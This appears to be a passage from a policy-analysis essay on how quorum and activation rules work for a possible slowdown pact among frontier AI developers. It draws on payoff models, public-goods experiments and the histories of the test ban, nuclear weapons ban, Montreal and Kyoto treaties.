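Without a quorum, the six-firm pact shrinks to four. If all six have joined and one leaves, the other five still gain by continuing, so the leaver gets 15 instead of 8. A second leaver gets 12 instead of 5. The departures stop there because a third would leave only three firms, which would lose by continuing and so would give up. With 60 firms and the same cost and benefit, the pact would still shrink to four. Barrett (1994) similarly concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that pacts no third party can enforce achieve little when many countries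 share the resource.

Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) were more hopeful about climate agreements with a minimum ratification level. They found that having many countries may even improve a treaty's prospects, and that the best level is fairly robust to changes in circumstances. The first finding matters little for frontier developers, because there are few of them. The second would be very useful if it held for them, but in the six-firm model the best quorum changes quickly once the firms differ.

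### A firm that refuses

Suppose slowing down costs one of the six firms 20. Even if all six slow, that firm's benefit is 18, for a net loss of 2, so it refuses and a pact that requires unanimity never starts. With a quorum of five, the other firms can go ahead without it. Each of them gains 5, and the firm that refused gains 15.

The other five could instead pay it to join. Under unanimity they would gain 8 each, so 0.4 from each would cover its loss. But the pact can't start without it, so it could hold out for almost all of their combined gain of 40. *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule* (Li, Fujita and Zhang, 2024) models a treaty in which some countries pay the rest to join, and applies the quorum to the countries that pay. Paying a rival AI company to hold back its products would probably make the antitrust problem worse.

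The drafters usually won't know which firms will refuse. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a study of treaty ratification, treats minimum participation clauses as a response to this kind of uncertainty. Suppose each of the six firms has the same independent chance of facing a cost of 20, and whenever enough firms are willing, exactly enough join to meet the quorum. The table shows the six firms' expected total gain.

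| Chance that each firm refuses | Quorum of six | Quorum of five | Quorum of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 42.5 | 39.8 | 32.0 |
| 10% | 25.5 | 35.4 | 31.5 |
| 20% | 12.6 | 26.2 | 28.8 |

Unanimity is best only if each firm's chance of refusing is below about 3 percent. A quorum of five is best between about 3 and 16 percent, and a quorum of four is best above that. These thresholds depend on the chosen costs and benefits, but they suggest that requiring unanimity makes sense only when drafters are very sure that no firm will refuse.

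The findings are less clear-cut when the parties are unequal. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) finds that requiring full participation would be efficient, but it also studies which rule countries would choose for themselves, which may not be the efficient one. Harstad's *Flexible Integration* finds that letting parties opt out works better when they differ widely and when each one's conduct has little effect on the rest. AI developers differ widely, which favours flexibility, but one developer's conduct can affect all the others, which favours a stricter rule.

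Harstad's best mechanism combines a minimum participation rule with one that makes participation mandatory. Companies could write the minimum into a pact themselves, but they would need a government to compel anyone to join.

### When outsiders take the members' business

The example so far assumes that outsiders do members no harm. Suppose instead that each outsider competes with the members for customers and staff, which lowers each member's gain by 2. With *s* members there are 6 − *s* outsiders, so a member now gains 3*s* − 10 − 2(6 − *s*), or 5*s* − 22.

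| Members | Member's gain without rivalry | Member's gain with rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Three | −1 | −7 |
| Four | 2 | −2 |
| Five | 5 | 3 |
| Six | 8 | 8 |

Rivalry raises the smallest workable quorum from four to five, just as it ruled out a quorum of eight in the ten-person example with refund bonuses. Suppose slowing costs *c*, each member adds a benefit *b*, and each outsider imposes a loss *d* on each member. In a pact among *n* firms, members break even when their number is *s* = (*c* + *dn*)/(*b* + *d*). In the six-firm model, four members are enough if *d* is below 1, five are needed if *d* is between 1 and 5, and all six firms must join if *d* is above 5.

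Rivalry also makes refusing more attractive. If the one firm outside takes the business that five members lose, it gains another 10 on top of its 15.

The firm with a cost of 20 then becomes a much bigger problem. It won't join, so the quorum can be at most five, and five members gain only if *d* is below 5. With two such firms, the quorum can be at most four and *d* has to be below 1. A workable quorum has to be high enough that members still gain despite competition from outsiders, and low enough that the willing firms can reach it. If competition is fierce and even one firm refuses, no quorum meets both conditions.

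The developers could change the pact instead of the quorum. A shorter slowdown should lower *d*, so the same six firms might need only four members for a brief slowdown but all six for a long one.

For AI, the model's weakest assumption may be that each firm that slows adds the same benefit of 3. If one reckless developer can cause the catastrophe the others are trying to prevent, the first five firms to slow may add very little safety and the sixth may add most of it. A quorum of five would then be too low even without rivalry. If the danger comes mainly from the two or three leaders, a smaller pact that includes them could achieve most of the benefit, so its membership would matter more than its size.

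### Would the others really do nothing?

Unanimity deters free-riding only if a refusal ends the slowdown, which is doubtful in the model without rivalry. If the sixth firm refuses, the other five can sign a new pact with a quorum of five and get 5 each instead of nothing. A sixth firm that expects this will refuse and wait for its 15.

The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, raised this objection in its Third Assessment Report. It accepted that a quorum of every affected country could sustain full cooperation, provided each country gained from the agreement. But it thought the threat to do nothing without full membership would not be credible in the vast majority of cases. It added that treaties usually end up with more parties than their quorum requires, and a party beyond the quorum can't stop the treaty by leaving.

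Rivalry can make the threat to refuse any pact short of unanimity credible. Suppose each outsider reduces each member's payoff by *d*. If *d* is more than 5, five firms would lose by going ahead without the sixth, so refusing is in their interest. If *d* is 2, they would still gain 3 each and be tempted to proceed. The case for requiring unanimity is therefore strongest among close rivals, for whom no smaller pact is worthwhile.

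Bargaining among the firms may not solve this problem, though some economists would expect it to. According to the Coase theorem, parties that can make and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that each party first has to decide whether to take part in the bargaining. Once they add this step, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs can rule out the efficient one.

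The number of parties also matters. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that bargaining between two parties is efficient whether or not participation is voluntary, but with more than two, voluntary participation can make every outcome in their model inefficient. A pact between two leading developers should therefore be easier to agree, but it could still leave them worse off. In the six-firm model, two members would lose 4 each even if the other four firms took none of their business.

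### Groups of four

Experiments can test whether people hold out for full membership. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, had groups of four play 20 rounds at the University of Amsterdam. In each round, every player received 20 points and said whether they were willing to commit all of them to a shared fund. The volunteers learned how many others had volunteered, then voted on whether to go ahead. A single vote against stopped the pact. Players who hadn't volunteered could keep their points and still benefit from the fund.

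In one version, each point in the fund returned 0.4 points to each of the four players, so a group needed at least three members to gain. In the other, it returned 0.65, so two were enough. If players cared only about their own points, the most plausible prediction was a pact of exactly the minimum size, with everyone else free-riding.

That mostly didn't happen. All four players joined 83 percent of the pacts that started in the first version and 68 percent in the second. When only three players volunteered in the 0.4 version, going ahead would have given each of them about 23 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, and the fourth player up to 44. The three volunteers went ahead in only 15 of 65 cases. When all four volunteered, they went ahead 69 percent of the time overall and 94 percent in the last five rounds.

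This is evidence against the IPCC's view that the threat to do nothing is rarely credible. The three volunteers usually resisted the temptation that is supposed to undermine unanimity. No rule required them to, since the quorum was whatever they would accept.

However, players lost less by rejecting a small pact than the theory implies, because they kept contributing when no pact formed. In the 0.4 version, they contributed an average of 4.2 points in such rounds, which works out at earnings of about 22.5 points per player, almost as much as a member of a three-player pact received. In the 0.65 version, they contributed an average of 8.5 points, which works out at earnings of about 33.6, while a two-player pact with no help from outsiders would have given its members only 25 each, so some of the rejections may have been sensible.

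The freedom to form pacts still helped in the 0.4 version, where players contributed 10.6 points on average, compared with 5.0 in groups that had no way to bind themselves. With the higher return, the overall difference was not statistically significant.

Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2013), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, fixed the quorum in advance, also in groups of four. Some groups needed all four members, some needed at least three, and others tried for all four first and then, if that failed, for at least three. Groups did best overall when they needed all four or tried for all four first, even though players with a second attempt could refuse the first and wait for the lower quorum. If developers behave similarly, they could seek unanimity by a deadline and fall back to a smaller quorum if that fails, which would protect them against a single firm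 that refuses any terms.

### Groups that choose their own quorum

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund's 2011 experiment is closer to a negotiation over activation terms. Six players first voted on the quorum. For a minute, they could see one another's votes and change their own, and the number with the most votes became the quorum. They then decided one at a time whether to join, with a running count on screen, so each knew when a refusal would stop the pact.

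Joining cost 10, and each contribution paid an average of 4.5 to every player. In half the sessions, all six contributions were useful, so a pact of six was best for the group. In the other half, contributions after the third added nothing, so the best pact had three members and three free-riders. The table combines sessions in which all players earned the same from the public good with sessions in which some earned more than others.

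| | All six contributions useful | Only the first three useful |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group chose a quorum of six | 86 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| Pacts that then formed | 82 | 22 |
| Rounds in which the group chose a quorum of three | 6 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Pacts that then formed | 4 | 28 |
| Average share of the maximum possible earnings | 87.5% | 68.7% |

Unanimity worked well when the group needed everyone. Players mostly voted for it and then almost always joined. McEvoy and colleagues compare the 87.5 percent with averages of 22 to 60.5 percent in earlier coalition experiments that had no minimum membership rule, though those games weren't identical to theirs.

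The quorum of three failed more than half the time, even though each member of an equal-payoff pact would have gained 3.5. In 29 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the pact had voted for a quorum of at least three, and 18 of those players had voted for exactly three. They seem to have wanted other players to form the pact of three. AI developers could do the same, so a company's public support for a modest quorum is poor evidence that the company intends to join.

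Unequal payoffs may also make a pact that requires unanimity less likely to form. In the sessions where only three contributions were useful, groups with equal payoffs chose a quorum of six in 12 rounds and formed the pact every time. Groups with unequal payoffs chose that quorum in 19 rounds but formed the pact in only 10. The players with lower payoffs stood to gain 2 from such a pact, while the others stood to gain 5. But there were only three groups of each kind, so one stubborn group could account for much of the difference.

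### Why players reject pacts that pay

Both sets of experimenters attribute the rejections to aversion to inequality. They borrow a model in which a player who falls behind others subtracts from their own payoff α times the average amount by which the other players are ahead, where α measures how much the player minds being behind.

In the six-firm model without rivalry, a member of a four-firm pact gains 2 and falls 10 behind each of the two outsiders. The average gap across the other five firms is 4, so a member whose envy has weight α values the pact at 2 − 4α and rejects it if α is above 0.5. A member of a five-firm pact values it at 5 − 2α and rejects it only if α is above 2.5. Nobody falls behind when all six join, so envy gives equal firms no reason to reject a unanimous pact. It can, however, make a firm insist on a larger quorum than money alone would justify.

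The model also explains why players accepted partial pacts more readily when the fund paid more. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, a player would reject a three-member pact only if α exceeded 0.48 at the lower return, or 2.23 at the higher one. The threshold rose because members gained more at the higher return, while the gap between them and the outsider stayed the same.

Players may have had a strategic motive as well. The groups stayed together for 20 rounds, so rejecting a three-player pact in one round could lead the fourth player to join later. In the 0.4 version, bringing in the fourth player would raise each member's payoff by about 8 points in every later round, easily making up for the few points lost. The published results don't cleanly separate this motive from a dislike of unfairness. The difference matters for AI because developers with only one or two chances at a pact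 have much less reason to punish a holdout for the sake of later rounds.

### From the laboratory to the boardroom

The laboratory groups are about as small as the group of frontier developers, so in size the experiments fit AI better than they fit a climate treaty with almost 200 parties. Other features transfer less well. A typical player in Amsterdam earned about €24, had 20 rounds in which to learn, and could not break a promise once the pact had started. A developer would risk billions, answer to shareholders, and face a partner that might cheat.

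Companies could reject the same partial pacts as the students did for purely financial reasons, because falling behind a rival costs a company money (the loss *d* in the six-firm model). They might care less than students about fairness, since a board could have trouble explaining why it turned down a profitable pact just because a rival would profit more.

A more serious limitation is that every player in these experiments, unlike the firm with a cost of 20, stood to gain from a pact that included everyone. The results therefore support unanimity among parties that all want a joint slowdown, but they don't show what happens when one party would rather race.

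*Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) reports on a worldwide survey of delegates to climate talks, in which small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large membership requirements. This makes sense because a high quorum can make even a small country's signature essential. Smaller AI developers have the same reason to ask for unanimity, whether or not they intend to sign.

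## Two nuclear treaties: 44 named states against any 50

Unlike the players in those experiments, governments negotiating over nuclear weapons don't all want a pact that includes everyone. Two treaties with opposite activation rules show what can happen when some parties would rather stay out. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it (formally consented to it, usually after a vote in parliament). Thirty years later, nine of them still have not ratified it, so the treaty is not in force. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 prohibits the weapons themselves and needed ratification by any 50 states. It took effect in January 2021, but no state that has nuclear weapons has joined.

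### How the list reached 44

Governments negotiated the test ban from 1994 to 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. According to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), they paid little attention to the activation rule until the last few months, expecting to settle it easily at the end, as they had for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Most governments preferred a flexible rule, and several wanted only a minimum number of states. Japan suggested 30 and Australia 60. Sweden's draft required 40, including the five declared nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Russia, Britain and China also insisted on including India, Israel and Pakistan, which were capable of nuclear testing and had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston,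 objected that a minimum number alone offered "no guarantee of adherence by all—or indeed any" of the countries that mattered.

China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia wanted to be sure that China would join, and may have thought it would not do so without India. Britain apparently believed that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan enough to sign, and that India would then join to avoid being left alone outside the treaty. Instead, Pakistan refused to sign before India did.

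Naming the eight states outright was too awkward. In March 1996 Britain suggested a formula that picked out exactly those eight. Arab states feared it would legitimise Israel's nuclear status, while Israel wanted to keep that status ambiguous. The drafters therefore looked for a neutral criterion that would cover all eight. They first tried a list of 37 states that were to host certain monitoring facilities. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, later said he had put the list in his May draft as a placeholder, but Russia declared it final. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the monitoring system.

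The final version is Annex 2 of the treaty, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). It lists the states that belonged to the Conference on 18 June 1996, formally took part in that year's session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with power or research reactors. The Conference had admitted 23 new members the day before, which brought Israel and North Korea onto the list. The requirement to have taken part kept Iraq off it. Johnson explains that the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify. The drafters evidently understood that a place on the list gave a state bargaining power, but they still included India.

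The neutral criterion also raised the number of states with a veto from eight to 44. If each state had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 66 percent with eight states but only 10 percent with 44. Bangladesh, one of the added states, had no nuclear ambitions and told the Conference that its decision would depend on "budgetary arithmetic", according to the Acronym Institute. It eventually ratified. Egypt, Iran and North Korea, which were also added, have not.

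### India's objection

India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament, which they would not do, and it objected to being on the list. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said India would accept no wording that affected its sovereign right to decide whether to join. She added in July that countries insisting on including India "did not want the Treaty to enter into force". India also called the clause unprecedented in multilateral practice, according to the *History of the Treaty* by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA).

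The clause did not legally oblige India to do anything, as Ramaker stated on the record, but it let India block the treaty. A listed state that refused to join would also be blamed for keeping the treaty from taking effect for everyone else, and that pressure was the reason for listing it. The Indian magazine Frontline (1999) described the clause as a device to catch states such as India, Pakistan and Israel. In early June 1996 the American analyst George Perkovich had warned governments that the clause would inflame Indian politics. He argued that making the treaty depend on India was self-defeating if India was unlikely to join.

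In August Ghose proposed that the treaty take effect once any 65 states had ratified it, and warned that India would block the text if the entry-into-force clause still included India. It did, and India blocked the text in the Conference. Australia then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. Ghose's proposal might therefore have got the treaty through the Conference and kept India's monitoring stations in the system, although India probably still wouldn't have signed.

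### The tally in 2026

By August 2026, 179 states had ratified the test ban treaty. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) identifies the nine of the 44 named states that have not.

| Position | Annex 2 states |
|---|---|
| Ratified (35) | Algeria, Argentina, Australia, Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Democratic Republic of the Congo (listed as Zaire), Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Netherlands, Norway, Peru, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, United Kingdom, Viet Nam |
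| Signed but never ratified (5) | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then withdrew ratification (1) | Russia |
| Never signed (3) | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

At the end of 2008, 148 states had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 named states had not, the same number as today. Indonesia has since ratified and Russia has withdrawn its ratification, so the treaty is no closer to activation after 31 more ratifications.

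Russia ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023 to match the United States, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026). Because it was not in force, Russia could withdraw its ratification over a grievance about parity. A long wait for the last party gives those that joined early time to change their minds, and the same would be true of the AI researchers' pledge to stop work together.

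### Would another rule have worked?

The ratification record makes it possible to check the other rules that governments proposed during the talks.

| Proposed rule | Met by 2026? | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 (Japan), 60 (Australia) or 65 (India) | Yes, by 2008 at the latest | Nobody |
| Any 40, including the five declared nuclear powers (Sweden) | No | United States, China, Russia |
| The eight nuclear-capable states (Britain) | No | The same three, plus India, Israel and Pakistan |
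| 65 of the 68 states with past or present reactors (Iran) | No | At least nine, where the rule allows three |
| After five years, any 75, unless a conference of ratifiers stops it (Ramaker) | Yes, by 2008 at the latest | Nobody |
| All 44 (the treaty) | No | Nine |

The treaty would have taken effect only under a rule that did not depend on the nuclear powers. Of the eight states that the drafters cared about, only three ever ratified it: Britain, France and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. A rule requiring a majority of the eight would therefore have failed. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 to 48 in 1999, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Opponents raised concerns about verification and the upkeep of the American arsenal, which they would have had under any activation rule.

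This comparison assumes states would have behaved the same under a different rule, and Johnson gives reasons to doubt that. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect. When it was about to do so without the United States, the Clinton administration told the Senate that Americans would lose important posts and influence over decisions if the country stayed out, and won ratification in time. France and China joined the NPT in 1992, more than twenty years after it took effect. A test ban already in force might also have attracted holdouts, though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT.

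The list also gives the missing states an excuse to wait. Egypt appears to be waiting for Israel, and Pakistan tied its signature to India's. Because nine states are missing, no single one can activate the treaty by ratifying, so none can be sure that its refusal makes any difference. Tabarrok's example of a dike that needs every resident has the same problem.

The clause probably did not cause India or the United States to refuse, but it kept the treaty from binding willing states. Russia may be the most serious loss. Under a headcount rule, the treaty could have bound Russia in the early 2000s and made leaving harder. But Russia may have ratified in 2000 partly because it knew the treaty could not bind it before the United States and China.

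### What works without entry into force

The treaty's monitoring network already operates. In Chernenko's interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, says that more than 90 percent of the network's 337 planned facilities are ready. Russia hosts 32 of them and still sends their data, even though it has withdrawn its ratification. When North Korea tested a device in 2006, the network was about 60 percent complete. More than 20 stations recorded the explosion, and signatories had a preliminary analysis within two hours. Two weeks later, a station in Canada, about 7,000 kilometres away, detected radioactive xenon from the test.

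Inspectors can't visit the site of a suspected explosion until the test-ban treaty enters into force. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries went to Namibia to practise on-site inspections.

The main nuclear powers have also stopped testing. France and China last tested in 1996, and the United States in 1992. Floyd counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed, have carried out all the tests since 1998.

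This restraint is good for the world, but it weakens the activation rule because a listed state can refuse to ratify without prompting new tests. China and the United States therefore benefit from each other's moratorium and the monitoring data without accepting a legal ban or inspections.

The moratoria are also easier to abandon than a treaty in force. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing to be on equal terms with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both countries deny it. An on-site inspection might settle such a dispute, but inspections are unavailable because the activation clause has kept the treaty from entering into force.

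The treaty allows the states that have ratified it to hold conferences about the delay. They can decide by consensus on measures to speed up the remaining ratifications, but they cannot waive the condition. The Acronym Institute reports that delegates in the 1990s nicknamed this a "handwringing conference". A draft declaration for the September 2025 meeting, on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, regrets "the absence for many years of any further progress" and urges the nine states to ratify.

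The parties can't use the treaty's amendment article to change the list either, because that article applies only after entry into force. Annex 2 therefore still reflects the reactors of the mid-1990s. The United Arab Emirates has since built four power reactors but isn't on the list. Johnson suggests that if only one or two listed states had still not ratified, the others could agree to apply the treaty provisionally among themselves. The United States objected to a similar idea during the negotiations because it would give inspectors no legal authority over an unwilling state suspected of testing.

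### Any 50

Article 15 of the prohibition treaty, by contrast, brings it into force 90 days after any 50 states have ratified it. The treaty opened for signature in September 2017, Honduras became the fiftieth party in October 2020, and it took effect on 22 January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none could delay the treaty's entry into force by refusing to ratify it.

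Supporters argue that the treaty puts nuclear weapons under the same kind of comprehensive ban as biological and chemical weapons. They expect the stigma against nuclear weapons to grow as more states join, and to influence governments and investors even in countries that stay out. They can point to France, which never joined the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests but stopped such tests after Australia and New Zealand invoked that treaty against it at the International Court of Justice.

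Entry into force also created duties that don't depend on the nuclear powers. Members must assist victims, clean up contaminated land and promote wider membership (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026). The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons, told members in 2022 that it wanted to see what help victims would get and whether it would be "at scale", according to the Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*. Undecided parties can judge a pact in force by how it works in practice, but they can do this only in part for the test ban treaty, which is still not in force.

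The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join. They argued that a ban that ignored the security reasons for nuclear deterrence would not eliminate a single weapon. No other NATO member has joined. The critics have been right about the weapons so far, since every nuclear-armed state has kept its arsenal. The first 50 parties had no nuclear weapons to give up and had already renounced them in the NPT or in regional treaties. The new treaty added some restrictions, such as a ban on hosting another country's weapons, but the outcome fits Weston's warning about headcounts well.

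Comparing the two treaties does not isolate the effect of the activation rule, because giving up an arsenal is a far greater sacrifice than giving up tests. A different rule would be very unlikely to have persuaded the nuclear powers to disarm. If the prohibition treaty had required their ratification, it would have no legal force. The test ban would be in force if it had needed any 50 states, with Britain and France as its only nuclear-armed members.

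### Narrower lists and narrower headcounts

An AI pact that required any ten companies could take effect without the frontier developers, as the prohibition treaty did without the nuclear-armed states. Ten companies that build applications on other firms' models could activate the pact by promising not to run large training runs, and they would give up nothing. The announcement might embarrass the developers that stayed out, but it wouldn't slow them down. Counting only companies that train frontier models would prevent this, if the parties could agree which companies those are. A share threshold would also keep small firms from filling the quorum.

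Named lists have worked when they were short and everyone on them wanted the deal. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty needed only the three states that had negotiated it, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and took effect within three months. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, needed the same three plus any 40 others and took effect in March 1970. China and France, whose nuclear ambitions worried the drafters, could not block either treaty. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's drafters could have followed this model, but they named a state that had already said it would refuse to join.

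An equivalent agreement among AI developers would name only companies that had accepted the text and require a minimum number of others. That would work only if the named companies were willing to slow down while a rival such as xAI or a Chinese developer continued. If they weren't, leaving the rival off the list would remove its formal veto, but the named companies would still refuse to start without it.

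Where a longer list is unavoidable, the parties could agree on how to revise it before the pact takes effect. Removing a company that had gone out of business or fallen far behind should not require that company's consent. The parties could also set a smaller fallback quorum, as Gerber and colleagues did in their experiment and Ramaker did in his staged proposal. Ramaker's deadline was five years, which is far too long for AI. A deadline of a few months would give a reluctant developer less time to benefit from delay.

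## Thresholds set as a share: Montreal, Kyoto, Paris and ballast water

Unlike the headcount that activated the nuclear weapons ban, a share threshold can keep a treaty from taking effect without the parties that matter, as long as it measures the activity the treaty is meant to restrain. Four environmental treaties combined a share threshold with a headcount. The baseline in the table is the date of the figures used to calculate the shares.

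| Treaty | Parties needed | Share needed | Baseline | From adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 | Two-thirds of world consumption of certain chemicals | 1986 | 1 year 3 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 | 55% of industrialised states' carbon dioxide | 1990 | 7 years 2 months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 | 55% of world greenhouse gases | Latest figures reported by the day of adoption | 11 months |
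| Ballast Water Management Convention, 2004 | 30 | 35% of world merchant tonnage | Current | 13 years 7 months |

The Ballast Water Management Convention had the lowest share threshold of the four treaties but took the longest to enter into force, while the Montreal Protocol had the highest and took little more than a year. How hard a threshold is to reach evidently depends on much more than its size.

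### Montreal: penalties for staying out

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its entry-into-force clause, reproduced in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 16*, set a start date of 1 January 1989, provided that at least eleven states or regional organisations, together accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986, had ratified by then. Otherwise, the treaty would start 90 days after the conditions were met. They were met in time, according to a note in the treaty text on the legal website Qanoon.

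The Montreal Protocol's early obligations were fairly mild. The original text (FCDO 1990) froze each party's consumption at its 1986 level from the seventh month after entry into force, and a cut to half that level came later.

Production was also concentrated in a few chemical companies in industrialised countries, so a small group of governments could control most of the world's CFC supply. That made it possible to require a high share with as few as eleven ratifications.

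Concentration also strengthened the protocol's limits on trade with outsiders, because a country that stayed out risked losing both its suppliers and its customers. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, members had to ban imports of the chemicals from states that hadn't joined. Later steps restricted exports to those states and imports from them of products containing the chemicals.

The six-firm model from earlier shows why such penalties matter to the choice of quorum. A firm loses 10 by slowing down, and each firm that slows adds 3 to everyone's gain. Suppose the quorum is four and each member can impose a loss of 2 on each outsider without losing anything itself.

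| Other firms that join | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out, no penalty | Gain from staying out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Five | 8 | 15 | 5 |

With the penalty, joining is never worse for a firm than staying out, and is sometimes better. The drafters no longer need to require unanimity to discourage free-riding, so they can set a quorum that can be met even if one or two firms refuse, and still expect most firms to join.

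AI developers would find this hard to copy. Some rent computing power from rivals, but most have little to withhold that a competitor can't do without. Governments and chipmakers have more. Jointly refusing to deal with an outsider would also add to the developers' antitrust problems.

The protocol also made its restrictions hard to loosen. The parties could cancel the cut to half of 1986 consumption only if two-thirds of those voting agreed and those in favour represented at least two-thirds of consumption, according to a later copy of the text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018). Parties with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place. The AI developers' safety policies are much easier to loosen, since one careless rival can be enough to allow it.

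### Kyoto: how Russia got a veto

The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. *Decisions Adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (UN climate secretariat, UNFCCC, 1997) gives the official shares as 36.1 percent for the United States, 17.4 for Russia, 8.5 for Japan, 7.4 for Germany and 2.1 for Australia.

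Blocking the treaty took countries with more than 45 percent of the counted emissions, so no country could do it alone. In 2001 the United States pulled out. It argued that complying would cost too much and that the protocol was too lenient on developing countries, as Physics Today's *Russia to Ratify Climate Protocol* (2004) reports. The remaining countries had 63.9 percent between them, so the treaty could not take effect if they lost more than 8.9 points. Russia had almost twice that share and could now block the treaty by itself.

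| Countries that refuse | Share held by the rest | Further loss the treaty can survive | Countries with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45 points | None |
| United States | 63.9% | 8.9 points | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | 6.8 points | Russia, Japan, Germany |

When the United States left, Japan fell about a third of a point short of a veto, and it gained one when Australia also refused. By then Japan and Germany had ratified, so Russia was the only country that could still use a veto. The fifteen members of the European Union, which ratified together, had 24.2 percent and could also have blocked the treaty as a group, but nobody would have believed a threat to do so because they wanted the treaty badly.

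The American refusal raised the threshold for everyone else. If parties with a combined share *r* refuse, a threshold of *q* becomes *q*/(1 − *r*) of what remains. For Kyoto that is 0.55/0.639, or 86 percent of the remaining emissions. Similarly, if A refuses in the earlier example of five AI developers, a threshold of 67 percent becomes 96 percent of the remaining compute, and each of the other four gains a veto.

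No nearby threshold would have avoided the problem. Countries other than the United States, Australia and Russia had 44.4 percent of the group's emissions, so the treaty could have started without Russia only if the threshold had been about 44 percent or less. More than half of the group's emissions could then have stayed outside the treaty. A threshold above 63.9 percent would have let the United States block the treaty alone.

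The drafters could instead have excluded from the total any country that formally refused to join. Without the United States, Australia and Russia, the other countries had 69 percent of the total that excluded only the United States, well above the required 55. This rule would have weakened Russia's position, but a treaty that took effect without Russia and Australia would have covered less than half of the whole group's emissions, and some governments might not have wanted to be bound by it.

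The emissions threshold, not the headcount, delayed the Kyoto Protocol. Iceland became the 55th party in May 2002, according to Akarinohon's *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories*. *Russia agonizes over Kyoto Protocol* reports that more than 120 countries had ratified while the treaty was still 11 percentage points short of that threshold. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

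### What did Russia gain by waiting?

The best-documented concession concerns forests. Kyoto let countries offset some emissions with carbon that their managed forests absorbed, up to a limit. In 2001, after the American withdrawal, Russia asked to raise its limit from 17.63 to 33 megatons of carbon a year, according to its submission to the UNFCCC. At the Marrakesh conference that autumn, one draft decision, UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), would have set the limit at 25 megatons, and another UNFCCC draft would have set it at 33. The conference settled on 33.

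The increase amounted to up to 56 megatons of carbon dioxide a year, or about 2.4 percent of Russia's 1990 emissions. Its cash value is less clear, because Russia's emissions had already fallen below its limit, leaving it plenty of unused allowances to sell, and the United States would probably have been the largest buyer. The documents don't show that Russia would have refused to ratify without the increase.

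A second set of concessions concerned trade. Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and needed the European Union's agreement. In April 2004, the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, described Kyoto as valuable leverage in those talks. It suggested that Russia might promise to raise its domestic gas prices by about 20 percent a year for five or six years, and that the EU would have to settle for little more.

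Russia and the EU reached a deal in May. Space Daily reported that President Putin said afterwards that EU concessions on the WTO were bound to improve Moscow's attitude to ratifying Kyoto, and that he promised to speed up the process. Bellona, an environmental group, quoted him in translation as saying the EU had "met us halfway". He also mentioned remaining concerns and set no date for ratification.

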